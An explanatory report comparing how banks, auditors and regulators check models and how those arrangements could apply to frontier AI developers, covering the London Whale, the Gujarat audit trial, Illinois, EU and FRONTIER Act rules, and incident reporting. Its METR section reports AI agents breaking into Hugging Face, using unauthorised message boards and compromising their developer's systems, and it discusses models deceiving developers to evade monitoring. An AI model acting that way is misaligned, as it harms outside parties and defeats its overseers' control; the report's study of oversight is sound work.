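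Validators still depend on the same employer as the developers for their salary and promotion. But the bank loses money when a credit model is too optimistic, so a well-run bank has its own reason to listen to a validator who blocks such a model, even if this annoys the head of lending. That reason is weaker for a model that measures how much risk the bank may take, because an optimistic result lets traders take larger positions and earn larger profits as long as nothing goes wrong.

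### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase had most of these arrangements on paper in January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7. Its Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. Their positions became so large that traders at other firms nicknamed one of the London traders the "London Whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) put the bank's loss on these trades in 2012 at no less than $6.2 billion.

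The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 trading days out of 100. In January the office exceeded its limit and sought approval for a new VaR model its own staff had developed. The bank raised the limit in anticipation of the new model, which its "independent Model Review Group" approved late that month, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not become more cautious.

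The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste figures from one to the next. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes this description from the bank's own report on the losses. The modeller also meant one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent. Halving these movements made the market look less volatile than it was.

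The modeller had never built a VaR model before and received too little support, according to the bank's report, quoted by Henrico Dolfing (2024). The modeller also reported to a trader, who urged him in a January 23 email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank later found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work as a result. The reviewers relied on limited back-testing (checking a model's forecasts against past results) and did not compare the new model with the old one. They approved the model even though they knew about the manual spreadsheets.

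CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that the bank never automated the calculations and that some of the investment office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. The OCC later called the way the bank had put the model into use "shocking", according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate findings.

The bank had other warnings. One limit allowed the office to lose no more than $5 million if credit spreads (roughly, the price of insuring against default) widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio broke this limit on January 6, and by mid-April its exposure exceeded it by more than 1,000 percent. The traders asked for a higher limit. The bank did not grant one, but it did not make them sell anything either. It replaced the limit in May.

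Another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. One of the office's risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage". The same model helped determine how much capital the bank had to hold. To lower the result without changing the model, the office's head of quantitative analytics proposed dividing trades between two capital calculations in whatever way gave the lowest total. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained recorded calls in which colleagues warned him not to put such ideas in emails. The bank then let him design the initial split. Validators who had checked only the formulas would have missed this, because the manipulation was in how the trades were divided.

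The public could not see the model change either. In April JPMorgan published an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. In May it returned to the old model, which put the figure for the same quarter at $129 million. Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* quotes the bank's explanation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bank said it believed there had been no model change to disclose, because it had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report.

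The reviewers most clearly lacked influence. They had seen a good reason to hold the model back, but the investment office got its approval without fixing the fault. Their competence is also open to question, since comparing the model with the old one would have made them ask why the same positions suddenly looked half as risky. Their incentives are harder to fault because they do not seem to have gained anything from approving the model, but a powerful business unit that had broken its limit was putting pressure on them.

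In January 2013 JPMorgan accepted consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to improve its controls. That September it agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators, and in October another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator. The penalties totaled about a sixth of the trading loss. The board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013) objected that the bank's own investigation put much of the blame on junior employees and executives who had already left.

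The OCC had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan. The Senate investigators found that the bank had dodged the examiners' oversight, but also that the OCC had failed to investigate breaches of the bank's risk limits. The investigators recommended that regulators examine any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk, a rule that would have flagged the new VaR model on its first day.

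### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the three parts of validation and the principle that banks should validate models they buy from vendors. They also kept effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

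Other parts are looser. The 2011 letter told banks to maintain an inventory, while the new guidance describes one as "common industry practice". The agencies dropped the yearly review of every model. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use. The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it rested on statistical theory, even though the mistake was in its arithmetic.

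The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They consider smaller banks' own controls generally sufficient, unless those banks rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered, including credit models like the one in the example. The exclusion changes less for generative models than it seems to, because the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, covered only methods with quantitative output, and a chatbot's reply to a customer is not quantitative. But SR 11-7 did call for a "rigorous control process" for methods outside its definition, whereas the new guidance leaves each bank to work out suitable controls.

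The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted banks to match their effort to the risk. Banks had asked for changes to the guidance but had not asked for it to be withdrawn. In October 2025 a lobby group for retail banks, CBA (2025), called the 2011 text an effective foundation even for AI, but argued that clarifying it would make AI easier to adopt.

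The most disputed sentence in SR 26-2 states that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, more carefully, that non-compliance "alone" will not. Under a footnote in the main text, regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The sentence also restates a rule the agencies adopted in 2021, which stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Even so, it weakens the validators' position. Validators could once tell a reluctant executive that examiners would expect a review. Now an examiner who finds no review has to show that the omission endangers the bank or breaks a law.

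The OCC has also restricted when examiners can issue a matter requiring attention. A bank's conduct must meet a listed standard, and examiners must take account of financial risk, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. A $650,000 error at a large bank might not qualify, even if it revealed a weakness that could later cost much more. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such policies, because they could obstruct the oversight that growing AI risks require.

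Critics also object to the exclusion of newer AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to solve many of the problems themselves, especially those of AI agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. A more sympathetic column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. It says that SR 11-7 addressed the danger of using bad models, and that the new guidance also recognises the danger of not using models.

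Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to leave AI agents out altogether, because effective challenge does not depend on the technology. A bank that lets an agent make payments needs competent people with the power to stop it at least as much as a bank that uses a model to forecast defaults does.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. By June, examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

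In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) suggests that banks may rate a system by the possible consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Much of the framework resembles older practice. For example, a bank may keep an inventory and name accountable executives, and may need more independent validation for riskier uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

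Banks can predict many of the questions because the OCC framework sets out what examiners may ask. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they do not have to use it to assess themselves. Examiners therefore have no standard by which to call an answer inadequate.

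State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have similar material. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Britain and Canada

Other countries have moved in the opposite direction. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations for managing model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, so it can cover language models. Each bank must make one senior manager responsible for its whole system for managing model risk, which brings that system under the Senior Managers Regime.

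Canada's financial supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions can consider a model's autonomy when rating its risk, so they could rate an AI agent as riskier because it acts without approval.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (Britain) | E-23 (Canada) |
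|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Only if the output is quantitative | Excluded | Can be covered | Covered |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | Depends on the model | Depends on its tier | Depends on its risk rating |

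All four documents are guidance rather than statutes, but neither the British nor the Canadian text makes a promise about criticism like the American one. Nobody can yet show that these stricter versions work better, since E-23 is not in force and SS1/23 has applied for less than three years. But the stricter versions show that a regulator can cover new kinds of AI without prescribing how to test them.

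### What an AI laboratory could copy

An AI developer could adopt much of the bank's procedure with few changes. Its inventory would have to include unreleased models that its staff use, since a model can do harm before any customer sees it. It could assign models to tiers by the damage they might do, and place its validators outside the research and product teams. It could also approve a model with limits on its use, for example by giving a new agent to a small group of users before allowing it to act on everyone's accounts.

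The Senate investigators' recommendation would also be useful for AI. If a model looks much safer after its developer adopts a new test, the validators should run the old test as well and explain the difference.

Outcomes testing is much harder to copy. The bank in the example could compare its forecasts with more than a thousand defaults in a single year, but a developer hopes never to observe a catastrophe. Suppose it estimates the yearly chance of one at 1 percent. If the estimate is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. If the true risk is five times higher, the chance is still 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that the estimate was right, and each model would be obsolete long before then.

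Validators can still count smaller events, such as how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests in a trial or how many planted faults a monitoring system catches. A developer can set a pass mark for these in advance, as the bank did for defaults. But someone then has to infer the risk of a catastrophe from those results, and the validators cannot check that inference against experience.

A bank's validators also have outside support. The OCC assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks full time, while none of the three state laws on frontier AI places examiners inside a developer. Examiners did not prevent the London Whale losses, but the OCC could ask for records without waiting for the bank to publish anything.

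Banks also need a charter to operate and, in practice, deposit insurance to attract customers. Regulators can withdraw both. They are very unlikely to do so over one faulty model, but executives know that the bank depends on regulators' approval. A frontier developer needs no such licence. JPMorgan's shareholders bore the bank's trading loss, but a frontier developer's worst failures may mainly harm people outside the company, so it has less reason of its own to listen to a validator who wants to delay a release.

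The developer would therefore have to give its validators the influence that JPMorgan's reviewers lacked. It could, for example, let the head of validation block a release unless the board overruled the decision in writing. Directors who overruled it would have to record their reasons before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

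## Outside auditors and who controls them

An outside auditor can lose a client by objecting to a model, much as a validator inside the company can lose a promotion. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. An auditor in that position has a lot to lose by being honest, and a company that wants a clean report can look for an auditor known to be lenient.

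Lawmakers usually respond by banning certain financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit. An experiment in India tested a bigger change, in which companies no longer chose their auditors or controlled what they were paid.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

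Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

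*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator. The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new audit rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before.

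Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated the readings at a random 20 percent of the measuring points, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.

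In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

*error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings*

and averaged the errors, giving equal weight to water and air. An auditor whose readings all matched scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

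Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the plants under the old rules. For dust and soot from chimneys, auditors had reported 93 percent of plants under those rules as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where an invented figure passes without looking suspiciously low.

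| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

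Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports led to the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which Duflo and colleagues connect to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

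The researchers tested the new rules as one package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and even with those checks, auditors would still gain customers by being lenient if they were not randomly assigned. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when it began. But all these auditors became eligible at once, so something else might have caused the jump.

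The regulator later adopted part of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. The researchers belong to J-PAL's research network, and 3ie helped fund the trial.

The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Two teams can measure the same chimney within a fortnight and compare figures, but nobody can measure how likely a model is to escape its developer's control that way. Many figures in a system card are easier to check. A second team could rerun a random sample of the developer's tests on the same version of the model, and a large discrepancy would raise the same suspicion as it did in Gujarat.

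### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its act, SB 315, requires each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large, if that is later. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so the first auditors may have little conduct under that duty to examine.

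The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not hire a firm if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. But the developer can still replace an auditor after a critical report. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client, though even Gujarat's old rules did.

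The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but the ones for frontier AI are still being written, so the first few auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an adequate audit is.

The clause's main strength is the access it gives the auditor. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents that it published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor under this clause could ask for the assessments themselves, whereas The Midas Project could only compare OpenAI's public documents and ask why the risk tiers were missing.

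The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which requires developers to follow a framework, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A developer that commits to little in its framework can meet every commitment and pass. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them except where the framework also covers them.

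The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, name the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though a developer that fails to have an audit can be fined.

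Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the audit clause lets the developer withhold the redacted parts even if they ask to see the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected that they might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

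Illinois has adopted only one of the Gujarat safeguards, independent pay, and in a weak form. A developer cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result, but it still pays the fee. The act does not provide for random assignment, repeat checks or a reward for accuracy. A central fund to pay auditors would be fairly easy to add, because the state will already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few large developers and few firms able to audit them. The state could instead appoint auditors for fixed terms, which would stop developers from dismissing those they disliked.

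### Audits and self-assessment in the EU

The EU has more experience with compulsory audits of technology companies. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. As in Illinois, the company chooses the auditor, but the EU's independence rules are stricter. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it, and may audit the same company for at most ten years in a row.

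Platform auditors also have a wider task than the Illinois auditor. They check whether the platform fulfils duties such as handling complaints, and whether it has properly assessed the risks its service poses to society and taken reasonable measures against them. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. The platform may redact the public version of the report, but the European Commission receives the complete one.

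The first reports appeared in late 2024 and included negative findings about several large platforms, so auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. The audits were less useful on the hardest questions. The law does not specify what counts as a reasonable measure against, say, harm to teenagers' mental health, so auditors had to rely heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an outside opinion would have been most valuable. An auditor of frontier AI would face the same lack of a defined standard when assessing a developer's promise to keep risk "acceptable".

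For AI systems, the EU relies more on companies to assess themselves. Before a provider sells a high-risk system, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's rules. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider does this check alone. It reviews its own quality controls and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

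The main exceptions are some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products that already need an outside certificate under other EU laws. For these, a notified body, a private organisation approved by a national authority, examines the system or the provider's controls. The triage model would probably need one because it would also count as a medical device, while a model that decides on bank loans would not. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so there is a conflict of interest here too. Developers of general-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment, though the EU's AI Office can evaluate their models.

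### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September.

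The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The wording of this requirement is nearly the same as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a firm licensed by the Commerce Department.

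This verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so a vague framework could fail. The assessment would cover models used internally as well as those on sale. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model.

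The standard is less demanding than it sounds, because precautions count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to put a value on benefits that the developer has an incentive to exaggerate, and a model expected to be very profitable could pass despite a risk that most people would refuse.

| | Gujarat's new rules | Illinois | EU platform audits | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
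|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Developer | Platform | Developer, from licensed firms |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | None required | None required | The department can order one |
| Consequences for a poor auditor | Lower pay, possible loss of certificate | None in the act | Set by national law | Loss of licence |
| Regulator sees the full report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on request |
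| Subject of the audit | Pollution levels | Compliance with duties on frameworks and disclosure | Compliance, including steps against risks | Adequacy of precautions |

The department could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks, but officials would not have to use the power regularly or send a different firm. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a reason to be accurate, although the inadequate precautions might be discovered only after a disaster.

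The bill might also end the Illinois audits. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if officials find that the federal law's audit and reporting rules are at least roughly as strict.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

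Outside reviewers started work without waiting for these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms on which METR worked.

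Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

The agreement left out much that a regulator would want to know. The team did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period the team examined, from June 26 to July 13. The company has said that agents had been using unauthorised message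 boards during training since May, and that they went on to compromise its own systems after July 13. The team could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the high-level scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though the statement would count against METR if it proved false.

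The team depended on OpenAI for its evidence as well. It could not search the company's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had isolated after the attack. But it did test the evidence it received, by taking 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looking for the action behind each in the roughly 1,300 records of agents' work. It concluded that it had the records of agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. When the team complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more.

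Nobody could read all the records in six days, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident that it would have caught one. An auditor with more time could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. In a footnote, it explains that it needs strong working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on plants for fees, METR depends on developers for access, and working for free does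 not remove that dependence.

The inquiry is defensible because no law forced OpenAI to admit outsiders, yet it let them read over a thousand unedited records while its own investigation was still going on. METR calls this an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

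OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen OpenAI's findings in advance or agreed to check them. A reader who saw both reports could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

### Anthropic's risk report and levels of assurance

METR went further in October 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. It called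 the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The Illinois clause does not require an auditor to give this kind of opinion. Anthropic could have followed its framework exactly and still have published a weak argument for safety. During the review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Illinois, an auditor could see such examples, but the developer could remove them from the attorney general's copy if it could justify the redaction.

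An "audit" could be six days at a company's offices, a review of a written argument, or a year of testing. Accountants reduce this ambiguity by stating how much assurance they offer. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that it found no sign of a serious error. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has tested enough to say that the accounts are fair, though not to guarantee them. The EU requires reasonable assurance in its platform audits.

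*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of one system within a limited time. The highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would let a legislature require a minimum level and make it harder for a developer to pass off a brief visit as a full audit. But at the higher levels, each person with deep access to a developer's systems is another possible source of leaks, and few people have the skills for the work.

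### Suing the certifier

An auditor who may have to pay for a careless report has a strong reason to be careful. Europe's best-known test of this involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality controls. It announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. By the time the French health regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

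PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left each country to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, which made compensation possible for many of the women.

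The same fraud and much the same inspections led to both outcomes, so a certifier could hardly have known in advance what standard it had to meet. Repeat checks like Gujarat's would have addressed the problem more directly. An inspector who arrived unannounced and sampled the silicone would have had a good chance of catching PIP. EU law has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits.

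The FRONTIER Act goes almost to the opposite extreme. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations and the department's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Businesses that lost only money could not sue the verifier.

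Some protection is reasonable, because a catastrophe could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a small nonprofit that faced unlimited claims would probably refuse to examine the most dangerous models. But near-total immunity protects a careless verifier as well as a competent one. A cap on damages, set at several times the verifier's fee and covered by insurance, would still leave the verifier with something to lose. The insurer would also have a reason to check the verifier's methods before any harm occurred.

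## How failures come to light

A yearly audit may not find a failure until months after it happened, so a regulator also needs to hear about failures as they occur. The law can require developers to report them, and it can protect employees who report what their employer keeps quiet. Otherwise the regulator has to wait for a victim to notice, which is how the public first heard of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

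### What developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
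- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

Almost every item on the list requires that someone has already been harmed. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. Only the clause on deception covers a near miss. That clause reasonably exempts evaluations, because developers routinely run tests designed to elicit deception, and a state office would learn little from a report each time a test succeeded in doing so.

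California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. New York will give them 72 hours, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the amended act by the law firm DWT, and the Illinois General Assembly chose the same limit. In those two states, the 72 hours can start before the company is certain, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so putting off a conclusion does not extend the deadline. All three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

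California asks the developer to report the date of the event, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it will change, and it decides whether to correct the report later. Nobody can obtain these reports through a public-records request. Starting in 2027, the governor and the legislature receive a yearly summary without company names.

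The EU sets a lower bar for harm. Under the AI Act, a single death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident. So do serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was disrupted. EU law on medical devices is similar, so the company behind the triage model would have to report the patient's kidney damage once it learned that the model might have contributed, though it may never learn this.

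For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines. Developers that sign the code, as OpenAI has, must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. They must then send the EU's AI Office regular updates and a final report. But the Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report what an unreleased model did in a test.

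| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Time runs from | Discovery | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Learning that the model was involved |
| First recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
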